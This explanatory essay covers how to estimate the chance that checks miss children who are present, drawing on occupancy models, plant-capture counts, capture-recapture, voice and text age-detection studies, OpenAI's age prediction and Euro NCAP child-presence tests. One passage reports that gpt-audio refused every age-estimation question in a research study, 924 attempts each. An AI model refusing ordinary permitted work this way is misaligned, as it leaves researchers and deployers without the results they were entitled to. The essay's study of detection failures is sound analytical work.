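Some of these are easier to meet with animals than with people. *Using occupancy models to investigate the prevalence of ectoparasitic vectors on hosts* treats each prairie dog as a site and fleas as the species. The researchers could rule out false detections because fleas are easy to tell from lice, mites and ticks. They also handled each prairie dog separately, so one animal's history was unlikely to affect another's. Families with small children, however, often live near each other, and the infested structures in Brazil were similarly clustered. Valença-Barbosa and colleagues dealt with this by adding a covariate for infestation elsewhere in the same household compound. A firm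 could do the same for flats in one building.

Keeping the checks independent takes some organisation. An employee who saw toys on Monday will probably look harder on Wednesday. In Brazil, the teams swapped so that none searched the same structure twice, and nobody told them what earlier searches had found. The researchers noted the few exceptions and allowed for them in the analysis where they could.

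Later models allow presence to change over time or checks to raise false alarms. Unexplained differences in p between homes are harder to notice. MacKenzie and Royle warn that such differences make the model underestimate occupancy, so the firm would underestimate how many homes have a child.

### How well the estimates perform

MacKenzie and colleagues tested their model on simulated surveys, where they knew the right answer. They tried every combination of 20, 40 or 60 sites, ψ of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, p of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and two, five or ten visits, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the visits missing. They generated 500 data sets for each of the 243 scenarios.

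With at least five visits and a p of at least 0.3, the estimates of ψ were reasonably unbiased. With two visits, they were reasonable only when p was 0.5, and even then the standard error was about twice as large as with five. When p was low, the model tended to overestimate ψ if the true value was 0.5 or 0.7 and to underestimate it if the true value was 0.9. Some estimates went to 1, with misleadingly small standard errors. The paper therefore advises caution about estimates near 1 when p is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven visits. Losing 20% of the visits raised the standard error by only 11% on average.

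None of these scenarios had a ψ as low as 0.20 or as many as 200 sites, so they do not test the pilot directly. A low ψ also makes p harder to estimate, because only occupied sites provide information about it. The pilot estimates p from about 40 occupied homes, however many empty ones the firm also checks.

Sanderlin, Golding and colleagues (2021), in *Occupancy modeling and resampling overcomes low test sensitivity*, ran into this problem when they applied the model to people. In their simulations, each person in a county of 25,000 was a site and the COVID-19 virus was the species. With repeated testing, a cheap test that detects the virus 30% of the time gave estimates of the infection rate about as accurate as those from a test that detects it 78% of the time. But both tests gave their least accurate estimates when only one person in 1,000 was infected. Even the largest sample, 5% of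 the county, would then contain about one infected person.

Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly argued that the correction can do more harm than good because it makes estimates less precise. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues reran one of their simulations, with 55 sites, two visits and a true ψ of 0.4, and agreed that the uncorrected share of sites was closer to the truth in that case. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, was 0.017 for the uncorrected share and 0.047 for the occupancy model. They then simulated a species that was more common, with a ψ of 0.8, and harder to detect. In that simulation, the error was 0.271 for the uncorrected share and 0.075 for the model.

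The uncorrected shares in the two simulations were almost the same, so a surveyor could not tell from them alone whether the error was small or very large. I find this reply convincing for safety decisions, where a very large error is the dangerous case.

 

A larger sample would not remove the problem either. If the firm checked 2,000 homes three times each, the uncorrected share would still be about 17.5%. Its 95% interval would narrow to roughly 15.8–19.2%, which excludes the true 20%.

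MacKenzie and colleagues also applied their model to real data from Maryland, where volunteers listened for frogs and toads for three minutes per visit after sundown. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetlands (34%), and the model estimated that toads occupied 49%, or about 14 wetlands. The standard error was 0.13, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 24% to 74%. The correction is large and its size is very uncertain, even though the volunteers averaged almost nine visits per wetland. The correction hardly mattered for spring peepers, a small frog. Volunteers heard them at 83% of the wetlands, and the model estimated 85%, with a standard error of 0.07.

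### What the firm has to collect

To fit the model, the firm needs a separate result for every check of every home. A summary such as "child found at some point" is not enough, because it doesn't show which checks found a child and which did not. The firm should also record the covariates, such as the number of bedrooms, the time of each check, the method used and who made the check.

A check that never took place should be recorded as missing data, not as a 0. For example, an owner who doesn't answer the phone has not reported that there is no child. If the third of five checks did not happen, the model leaves p₃ out of that home's probability and uses the other four.

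The firm should ideally keep checking a home after it has found a child there. The later checks show how often a check misses a child who is present, though they add nothing to what the firm knows about that home. MacKenzie and Royle found that stopping at the first detection is often more efficient, but not when the rate of presence (ψ) is as low as 0.20. They also found that stopping then leaves less data for studying why the probability of detection (p) varies.

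Repeated checks do not require separate visits. *Post-Control Surveillance of Triatoma infestans and Triatoma sordida with Chemically-Baited Sticky Traps* used two traps in each dwelling, one baited and one not, as two checks. A firm could ask the owner and review an hour of footage. But if both checks cover an afternoon when the child is out, both are likely to fail for the same reason. MacKenzie and Royle recommend rotating observers among sites and changing the order of visits each day, so that differences in observers' skill or in time of day are not mistaken for differences between sites.

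### Why the pilot homes must resemble the others

The Maryland volunteers chose their own wetlands, so the 49% may not apply to the rest of the state. MacKenzie and Royle call it a "leap of faith" to generalise from sites that surveyors picked haphazardly. They give the example of surveying only places with old records of a species, where occupancy is probably higher than elsewhere.

A robot firm would more likely err in the other direction. The homes it can most easily recruit for a pilot belong to employees and enthusiasts, who may have fewer small children than its customers do. Parents may also be more likely to refuse repeated checks. Suppose the firm asks 300 owners, 200 agree, and a small child is present in 40% of the 100 homes that refused. The pilot would correctly estimate 20% for the homes that took part, but the rate among all 300 would be about 27%. More checks in the participating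 homes would not reveal the difference.

The detection probability p must also be the same after the pilot as during it. If pilot families know when a check is coming and bring the children to the door, p might be 0.7 in the pilot and 0.5 afterwards. With ψ at 0.20, the firm would estimate the remaining probability of presence after three clean checks at 0.7%, when it is really 3.0%. The pilot should therefore use the same checks, at the same times of day and with the same warning, as the firm will use when it decides where the robot may work alone.

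## Why do searches miss people who are present?

From the pilot, the firm learned that one check finds a child who is present about half the time, but not why the other half of the checks fail. A check succeeds only if five things happen in order:

- *Coverage*: the check includes the part of the environment where the person spends time.
- *Availability*: the person is there while the check is running.
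- *Sensing*: the sensor, or the human searcher, registers them.
- *Recognition*: the system identifies them as the kind of person it is looking for.
- *Reporting*: the result reaches whoever decides on the grant of autonomy.

The detection probability p is the product of these five probabilities. Suppose each check is an hour of footage from the robot's own camera, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.98. These invented numbers give

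p = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.98 ≈ 0.51.

None of the links looks weak, yet the check misses almost half the children. In the 200 homes that have a small child, the losses are:

| Link | Probability | Homes lost | Homes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.90 | 20 | 180 |
| Availability | 0.80 | 36 | 144 |
| Sensing | 0.85 | 22 | 122 |
| Recognition | 0.85 | 18 | 104 |
| Reporting | 0.98 | 2 | 102 |

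The largest loss comes from the 36 homes where the camera is in the right room but the child is at nursery. Even a perfect camera with perfect recognition software would raise p only to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.98, or about 0.71.

Using a detector's accuracy as p is therefore a serious mistake. If the software's developer advertises that it recognises 85% of small children and the firm puts 0.85 into the formula, the result after three clean checks is a 0.08% chance that a child is there, when the real chance is 2.9%. Across its 1,000 homes, the firm would expect to overlook a child in fewer than one home but would actually do so in about 24.

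Each probability in the chain must be estimated for the cases that passed the earlier links. If most of the footage comes from nap time, the children in view are mostly under blankets, and a sensing probability measured on children at play will be too high. Multiplying these probabilities gives p for a single check. More checks help only when the cause of a miss can change between checks, so they don't help with a bedroom that has no camera.

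### Posture and hidden legs

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how much sensing and recognition depend on how a person is standing. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities, with 194,909 pedestrians whose joints and orientation human annotators had marked. A detector gives each person it finds a confidence score, and its user ignores findings that score below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of the pedestrians on average, ranging from 6% for Cascade R-CNN to 42% for MGAN.

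A detector's confidence threshold matters as much as the choice of detector. YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, missed 20% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 62% at 0.75, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

Detectors missed pedestrians with a hidden ankle, knee or hip 21 percentage points more often, on average, than pedestrians with the same joint in view. The difference was 12 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 5 points for eyes, ears and noses. A typical missed pedestrian was behind a parked car, with only the head and upper body showing. Posture had a smaller effect than hidden legs. Detectors missed people standing with their legs together about 7 points more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent, and missed people seen from the side 3 points more often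 than people facing the camera. Missing people seen from the side is more dangerous on a road because they are usually crossing it.

A toddler behind a sofa also shows little more than a head. It is unclear how well the figures apply to a living room, because the images show streets and the people counted were all visible enough for an annotator to mark. The miss rates therefore leave out anyone the camera could not see, whom the chain accounts for under coverage and availability. They also measure only whether a detector finds a person, not whether it identifies that person as a child. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brandao in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. At that ratio, a detector that misses 20% of adults would miss 26–28% of children.

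The firm can't record the posture of a child it missed, so the occupancy model can't use posture to explain differences in p.

### Age from a child's voice

Young children mostly use AI systems by speaking, so an assistant without a camera might try to recognize a child by voice. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested this with large language models that accept audio directly. They used recordings of 28 American children aged 5 to 10 talking to a voice assistant, and of 250 American pupils aged roughly 8 to 11 talking to a science tutor. For each recording, they asked the model three times whether the speaker was over 13, three times whether the speaker was over 18, and three times how old the speaker was.

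Every speaker was under 13, so each "yes" to the first question is a miss. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and its successor gpt-audio, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Newer models may have quite different error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers that classified a child as over 13.

| Recording | Gemini | GPT-4o Preview | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
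| Ages 5–10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6 | – | 23.8 |
| Ages 5–10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5 | – | 39.5 |
| Ages 5–10, scripted, nine noise conditions | 6.1 | – | 17.4 |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 30 seconds | 11.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 15.5 | 42.5 | 29.7 |

Each model's value of p varies with the test conditions. Cutting the pupils' recordings from 30 seconds to 6 raised GPT-4o Preview's error rate from 2.5% to 42.5%, although the second figure is less certain because many requests failed. Some of the other figures are also imprecise, such as Nemotron's on spontaneous speech, which has a 95% interval of 26% to 54% because only 28 children were tested.

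Children are even harder to detect when a product converts speech to text first, as many voice products still do, because the text loses the pitch and articulation of a child's voice. Given transcripts of the 30-second recordings, Gemini and GPT-4o each classified the speaker as over 13 in 52% of their answers. This is a sensing failure in the chain, because the microphone picks up the evidence but the product discards it before the model can use it.

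Whether repeating a check helps depends on how a service combines the answers. In the firm's search, one detection is enough to establish that a child is present, so extra checks reduce misses. If an online service lets users retry an age check until they pass, a child needs only one wrong answer to be treated as an adult, so each retry makes a miss more likely. Across the nine noise conditions, Gemini was wrong only 6.1% of the time, but it judged each child's recordings 27 times and classified 19 of the 28 children as over 13 at least once.

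### Failures nobody notices

Stewart and colleagues' first results were much stranger. Gemini estimated the average age of the 5- to 10-year-olds at 36.8 years, when it was 7.4. It described their voices as resonant and mature, and it gave confident answers like these for 70 of 84 scripted recordings.

The cause was a software library that packages audio for Gemini. Programs often convert audio into text characters to send it over the internet, and version 0.4.0 of the library converted it twice. Gemini therefore received an unreadable string instead of each recording, and output a made-up age and a made-up reason. With version 2.0.0 of the library, Gemini's estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

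The fault produced no error message. Stewart and colleagues spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise and recording quality. None of those tests could have exposed the fault, because they all sent audio through the same library. The researchers found it by intercepting the outgoing data, which was exactly a third longer than it should have been.

The model can also change. In May 2026, while the study was under way, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused to answer both yes-or-no questions every time, in 924 attempts at each. When asked for an age, it sometimes offered to help and asked for the recording, which had already been sent. Stewart and colleagues could not tell whether the audio had reached it. A company that had validated an age check on the old model would have had no valid check after the switch.

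When a model refuses to estimate a user's age, it has neither detected a child nor found that no child is present, but the product must still treat the user as a child or an adult. That choice can determine the apparent error rate. Stewart and colleagues asked GPT-4o Preview 750 times whether a pupil in a 6-second recording was over 13. They got 259 usable answers, of which about 110 were wrong. The other 491 attempts ended in technical errors (284), refusals (166) or unclear replies (41).

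| Treatment of the 491 non-answers | Children classed as over 13 |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 110 of 259 (42.5%) |
| Count them as "child" | 110 of 750 (14.7%) |
| Count them as "adult" | 601 of 750 (80.1%) |

gpt-audio never answered, so its error rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on how non-answers are counted. A deployer who hears that a detector misses 15% of children should ask how the cases with no answer were counted. Treating non-answers as "child" is safer, but the low error rate then comes from that rule and doesn't show whether the model can recognise a child.

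One simple remedy is to treat a speaker as an adult only when the model both answers "yes" to the over-13 question and estimates an age of 13 or more. This worked fairly well, bringing the error rate on audio below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recording type. The highest error rate was 13.8%, for Nemotron with the 6-second recordings. The study included no teenagers or adults, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have had a perfect score, and the results can't show how many teenagers and adults the stricter rule would turn away.

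### Age from what someone writes

Text conversations offer even less evidence, perhaps a mention of homework or of a parent taking away a phone. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such clues in Chinese conversations. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, follows a set procedure in which it must quote the words that support its conclusion and check that they concern the writer, because a mention of school exams may come from a parent or from an adult remembering their own.

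The test used 1,665 conversations that never state the writer's age, 833 from minors (people under 18) and 832 from adults. The system found 90% of the minors. Machine-learning researchers call this share *recall*, and it corresponds to the recognition link. The system's language model found 88% with only a direct prompt, while a safety model retrained for the task found 53%.

The 90% figure comes from favourable conditions, because the conversations are synthetic and the program that generated them assigned the role of a minor. A real fourteen-year-old may leave fewer clues or be trying to pass as an adult.

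Results on harder examples were much weaker. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 test conversations, most of them difficult, and gave them to 50 adults without special training. The readers were right 72.6% of the time on average, but only 54.8% of the time on the five conversations closest to the boundary, which is hardly better than guessing. The system scored 60%, 77.5% and 65% in three runs on the same 40 conversations. Its published scores imply that it found 10, 14 and 10 of the 22 minors, a recall of 45% to 64%. Forty conversations are too few for a precise estimate, but a deployer with subtle cases probably should not count on 90%.

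The benchmark also doesn't test whether the system decides to check for a minor in the first place. A service may not want to estimate the age of everyone who writes to it, so Zhang and colleagues gave their system a separate rule for deciding when to look for signs of a minor. On 192 test requests, the system started the check in 86% of the cases that called for one. If the figures from the two tests can be combined, it would find 0.86 × 0.90, or about 78%, of the minors. With an earlier wording of the rule, it started the check in only 72% of the cases that called for one, which would lower the total to about 65%. Better recognition would not fix this coverage failure, because the system can't recognize minors it never checks for.

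When a conversation contains too little evidence either way, the system classes the writer as not a minor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not verify adulthood, and suggest that a deployed system could ask for clarification or take a conservative approach. Without such a change, the deployer would count a conversation with too little evidence to judge as a passed check, just like one with enough evidence and no sign of a minor.

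### Asking people

The simplest check is to ask whether a vulnerable person is present, but this can also fail at several steps. The question has to cover regular visitors as well as residents, and it has to reach someone who knows the answer. That person has to reply truthfully, and the reply has to reach whoever makes the decision.

Asking can fail through silence or through a false declaration, and the two need different treatment. Suppose the firm emails all 1,000 owners, and they reply as follows:

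| Reply | Small child present | No small child | Chance that a child is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| "No" | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| No reply | 40 | 80 | 33.3% |

In this example, parents of small children are twice as likely as other owners to ignore the email, perhaps because they are busier. Getting no reply therefore raises the probability that a child is present from 20% to 33%. A firm that treats no reply as a "no" would overlook a child in 100 homes, 60 where the owner falsely declared that no child was present and 40 where the owner didn't reply. If the firm holds back the robot until an owner replies, it would overlook a child only in the 60 homes with false declarations.

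Some people lie in their declarations to get the product, such as a teenager who wants the adult version of a chatbot. Others make honest mistakes, such as an owner who doesn't know that a lodger's daughter stays at weekends. A reminder email may get a reply from someone who forgot to answer, but it will do little to change the mind of someone who lied.

### OpenAI's age prediction

Online services have relied for years on users to state their own age, and OpenAI now also estimates it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), users are automatically placed in a version of ChatGPT with extra protections if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals behind the estimate, including how long the account has existed, the times of day when its user is active,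 patterns of use and the user's stated age. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer version.

The prediction model uses the stated age as an input, so a fourteen-year-old who claims to be 25 passes the age declaration and also gives the model a misleading input. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model can flag an account whatever birth date the user gave, but the company stops running it once an outside service has verified the user's age. If a parent verifies an account and a child then uses it, the model presumably can no longer find the child.

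The best-known figure for misses comes from the Wall Street Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises the Journal's reporting that OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that around 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 12 million minors a week who might have reached a planned mode for erotic conversations, the subject of the Journal's report. OpenAI had by then postponed the mode's launch indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

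It may also be too high. Teenagers who give their real age don't depend on the prediction, so if half of the 100 million did so, a 12% miss rate among the rest would mean 6 million missed. But minors who lie about their age may be harder to detect than the ones OpenAI used to measure the 12% rate. Neither article explains how the company arrived at that figure.

The 12% is the chance that the system classes a minor as an adult, not the chance that an account classed as adult belongs to a minor. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 100 million of a billion users are minors and the system misses 12 million of them, the accounts classed as adult belong to those 12 million minors and at most 900 million adults. About 1.3% of these accounts then belong to minors, which is a low chance for any one account but still amounts to 12 million people.

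OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. On its help page, OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. The 12% figure predates the August launch, so the system may have improved since.

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which testers at Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, posed as teenagers on accounts registered to adults. Over a week they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty and middle-school homework, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. They then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot replied with a remark about how people develop at that age, and the accounts remained classed as adult.

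In this case, the part of the system that holds the conversation recognised the user's age, but reporting failed and the part that sets the protections did not act on the age. Measuring how well the chatbot recognises a child would not have revealed the problem.

The test does not give a miss rate, though. OpenAI's model judges accounts, so 1,000 prompts gave it far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to detect someone. The testers were adults posing as teenagers, and signals such as the time of day may have correctly pointed to an adult. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. The test also does not show how often real teenagers register as adults, which a deployer would need to know to estimate how many children depend on the second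 check.

The same testers also tried a harder detection task, finding a teenager in crisis. OpenAI promises to notify a linked parent in some high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's full account of the tests, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. The four alerts that did arrive were all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler reports failures well after that. If the alerts do depend on a long history, their detection probability is close to zero in an account's first days, so the absence of an alert then is almost no evidence that the user is safe.

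## How can the chance of a miss be measured?

The pilot had to estimate ψ and p together because the firm didn't know which homes had a small child. If the firm knows where some children are, it can measure p directly by counting how often its checks find them. It can search homes known to have a child, or plant its own test cases. Otherwise it can compare two independent searches of the same homes, or rely on a laboratory's tests of the detector. These designs cover different parts of the chain from coverage to reporting, so a good result in one can leave much of p unmeasured.

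### Searching places known to be occupied

White-headed vultures are large but hard to find, because only about 5,500 remain across sub-Saharan Africa. Murn and Holloway (2016), in *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation*, wanted to know how many visits it takes to find them. Over three breeding seasons, Murn made 359 visits to 17 territories in South Africa's Kruger National Park, each with an active nest, and saw vultures on 72 occasions. Since ψ is 1 in such places, the estimator is simply

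p = checks that found the party / checks made.

That gives 72/359, or 0.20. Their statistical model, which allows for factors such as the time of year and driving speed, gives an average of 0.207 with a standard error of 0.033. Rearranging the formula for p* then gives the number of visits needed for any chosen chance of detection:

K = log(1 − p*) / log(1 − p).

For a 95% chance, K is 12.9, so a surveyor needs 13 visits. For a 99% chance, Murn and Holloway report 21 visits, although the rounded value of p gives 20. Both figures are rough because p is uncertain. Their 95% intervals are 9 to 20 visits and 15 to 31 visits. Murn and Holloway describe 13 visits as enough to be 95% confident that vultures are absent, which is the inverse fallacy again.

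In one territory, Murn saw no vultures in five visits. An ordinary survey could not have distinguished this territory from an empty one, but in this design all five visits count as misses. The design also wastes fewer checks. Only about 120 of the 600 checks in the firm's pilot were in homes with a small child. If the firm instead checked 40 families that it knew had a small child, every check would help to estimate p.

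The weakness of this method is that someone has to find the occupied places first. Murn and Holloway located nests by searching from vehicles, on foot and from the air, and with tips from park rangers. Nests that nobody found are probably harder to see, so the estimated p is likely to be too high for vultures in general. Similarly, the firm mostly knows about children whose families told it about them. A grandchild who visits on Sundays and whom the owner never thought to mention is unlikely to be in the trial and is also harder to find.

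The firm should mix in homes without children and not tell reviewers which are which, so that they don't look harder than usual. Reviewers should also work at their usual pace. In Murn and Holloway's model, roughly doubling the driving speed at least halved the chance of seeing a vulture.

### Planting test cases

A searcher who knows of no occupied places can create some. On the night of 20 March 1990, the US Census Bureau sent workers to count people in streets, parks and stations where homeless people were thought to spend the night. At a sample of these sites in five cities, researchers had stationed observers who dressed to blend in, stayed in the open and later reported whether anyone had counted them. Martin, Laska and colleagues, in *Issues in the Use of a Plant-Capture Method*, call these decoys *plants* and use them in two steps:

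p = plants counted / plants placed

total number of people = people counted / p.

Of the 216 plants at sites where observers saw a census worker, about 65% were sure that someone had counted them, or 77% if the "maybes" are included. The census counted 1,681 people at these sites. Martin and colleagues applied the method city by city and estimated that between 2,238 and 2,724 people were really there.

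Wang, Lysy and Béliveau (2024), in *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures*, reanalysed the data with a model that treats each "maybe" as a missing answer. Their results show how little a small trial can establish:

| City | Plants | Estimated p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 13 | 0.22 | 0.06–0.51 |
| Los Angeles | 25 | 0.69 | 0.49–0.84 |
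| Phoenix | 26 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.93 |
| New Orleans | 58 | 0.84 | 0.73–0.93 |
| New York | 94 | 0.69 | 0.57–0.78 |

The model assumes that, among plants whom nobody interviewed, the unsure ones were as likely to have been counted as the rest. Nobody can test this assumption. Wang and colleagues point out that it would fail if many of the unsure plants were sleeping in places hard to see into, because census workers would have been more likely to miss them. In that case, the estimated p would be too high.

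The main assumption of plant-capture is that plants are exactly as easy to find as the people they stand in for. The share of plants counted was 80–87% at sites where most observers reported no problems, but 56–72% at sites with problems such as blocked views, drug dealing or workers who skipped people. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend making the number of plants at each site proportional to the number of homeless people there. A firm that tests its robot mainly in tidy, open-plan flats would measure a p that doesn't apply to cluttered family houses.

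These percentages also leave out sites where observers never saw a census worker. In Chicago, half the observers saw none. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this omission tends to make p too high, but some workers may have counted people at those sites without the observers noticing.

New York repeated the exercise in 2005 with pairs of plants at 59 sites. *A Guide to Counting Unsheltered Homeless People* (Turnham, Wilson and Burt, 2008) reports that the count missed 18 of the pairs. *Estimating numbers of unsheltered homeless people through plant-capture and postcount survey methods* (Hopper, Shinn and colleagues, 2008) gives the number as 17, or 29%. Counters never came to some sites, and at others they did not approach the plants, usually because they made assumptions about who looked homeless, and in one case because they thought the plants were on an undercover stakeout.

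The plants stayed in view, so they could not show how many people were out of sight. To find out, the researchers asked people at soup kitchens and other services where they had spent the night of the count. Of 293 who had not been in shelters, between 31% and 41% had been in places that counters could not see. If 71% of visible people were counted and only 59–69% were visible, the overall p was between 0.42 and 0.49. This calculation is rough because the 71% refers to sites and the other figures to people, but it suggests that relying on the plants alone would have made the count look much more complete than it was.

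The firm could use a doll that imitates a child's breathing and movement, or arrange for an employee to visit with their own child. If the firm always puts the test case in front of the camera, the test leaves out coverage and availability. With the probabilities used earlier for the five links, the firm would measure 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.98, or 0.71, when the real p is 0.51. A poor imitation can make the measured p too low, because a detector trained on real children may miss a doll.

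### No misses in 30 trials

Suppose the firm plants 30 test cases and the detector finds all of them. The estimated miss rate is zero, but a detector that misses 9.5% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all 30, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. The trial therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%.

This figure is the *upper 95% confidence limit*. If a detector has no misses in n independent trials, the limit is the miss rate m for which (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so

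m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*.

| Trials with no misses | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the detector misses one of the 30 cases, the limit rises to about 15%.

Whether the miss rate is zero or 9.5% changes the probability that a child is present after a clean check. If the firm takes the result at face value and sets p to 1, one clean check lowers that probability to zero. With a miss rate of 9.5% and ψ at 0.20, the probability is 2.3%, and the firm should expect to overlook a child in 19 of its 1,000 homes.

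The limit also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases in which the firm will use the detector. Thirty trials with one doll in one show flat are closer to a single trial repeated 30 times. They would show that the detector works reliably on that doll in that flat, but the miss rate in other homes could be far above 9.5%. Running one test case in each of 30 homes would be much more informative. The firm must also report every trial. If it restarts the count after each miss without changing the detector, even a poor detector will eventually find 30 in a row.

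### Comparing two independent searches

Comparing two searches can reveal what each one missed, even when nobody knows which homes have a child. Suppose the firm checks 250 homes with two methods, both better than the single check in the running example. Method A is a questionnaire for the owner, and method B is a review of camera footage. A finds a child in 40 homes, B finds one in 30, and 24 homes appear on both lists.

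The 30 homes that B found serve as a test of A. A found 24 of them, so its p is about 24/30, or 0.80. If A's 40 homes are 80% of all the homes with a child, there are about 50 in total. The same reasoning gives B a p of 24/40, or 0.60. The general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is

N = N_A × N_B / m,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers that each method found and m is the number that both found. Here it gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two methods together found 46 different homes, so they both missed about four. The standard error of the total is about three homes. The occupancy model gives the same answer for two checks with different detection probabilities.

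The method requires closure, because a child who leaves between the two searches looks like a miss. It also requires correct matching between the lists, which is easy with addresses but harder with people. In *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, two teams in Cambodia counted homeless 13- to 17-year-olds on separate days. The first team showed each adolescent a cartoon, and the second team asked those it counted whether they remembered it. The researchers also compared details such as names, ages and home provinces. Failing to match some adolescents would have made the overlap too small and the estimated total too high.

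The most serious safety problem is that two methods may miss the same people. Suppose 100 homes have a small child. In half of them the child is easy to find, and each method succeeds 80% of the time. In the other half the child is hard to find, and each method succeeds 20% of the time. Within each group, the two methods succeed or fail independently.

| Homes with a child | Number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
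|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard to find | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 homes, when there are really 100. The firm would conclude that each method finds 68% of the children, when each finds only 50%. It would also believe that both methods missed about eight homes, when they missed 34.

The overlap is large because both methods keep finding the same easy homes, which makes each method look more reliable than it is. More generally, if a and b are the chances that A and B find the child in a particular home, the estimate is approximately

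N × (average of a) × (average of b) / (average of a × b).

This estimate is less than N whenever the homes that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It equals N if at least one method works equally well in every home. But if neither method could ever find some of the children, the estimate would leave them all out, because they would never appear in the data.

Two cameras in the same rooms are a poor pair, since neither can see a child in a room without a camera. A questionnaire and a camera are better because they usually fail for different reasons. But an owner who leaves a child off the questionnaire to get the robot may also keep the child away from the camera.

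The estimated total can also be too high, which makes the firm too cautious. This happens if employees put less effort into reviewing footage from homes where the questionnaire has already reported a child, because the overlap then shrinks.

### Laboratory certification of child detectors in cars

The clearest example of a standard test for detecting children comes from cars, where a child left inside can die of heatstroke. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, awards points to cars that can detect such a child. Its *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026, updated in July) covers children aged six and under and requires *direct sensing*, meaning that the car detects a person by heartbeat, breathing, movement or another sign of life.

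To detect a child left behind, the system must cover every position in the passenger compartment where a child is likely to be, including optional and removable seats. To detect a child who climbs into an unlocked car, it must also cover the driver's seat and the footwells. It need not cover the luggage area. When the driver locks the car with an unattended child inside, the first warning must start within 15 seconds. If the child is still there, stronger warnings must follow and repeat at least every minute for at least 20 minutes.

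Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025), the accompanying technical bulletin, sets out the scenarios for a child left behind:

| Child | Breaths per minute when asleep | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 30 | Asleep under a blanket, with a sunshade over the seat |
| One year old | 22 | Asleep or awake under a blanket |
| Three years old | 20 | Asleep or awake under a blanket |
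| Six years old | 18 | Asleep or awake |

Sleeping children must keep their heads and limbs still, so breathing is the only movement left to detect. If a system reacts to people of any age and the manufacturer shows that newborns are the hardest to detect, the manufacturer needs to supply data only for newborns.

Most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which submits a dossier on how the system performs in these scenarios. The laboratory then makes a few checks of its own, using a newborn dummy in a rear-facing child seat and a three-year-old dummy or a person in a footwell. If the system distinguishes children from adults, the laboratory also tests it with a six-year-old dummy or a person.

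According to 4activeSystems' *All CPD Dummies Now Officially Euro NCAP Certified* (2026), the company's range of dummies now covers newborns to six-year-olds. The dummies reproduce breathing and small movements in four states, from deep sleep to fully awake, and their material reflects radar as human tissue does. Euro NCAP still tells manufacturers not to rely on test tools alone during development, because real people's breathing varies so much.

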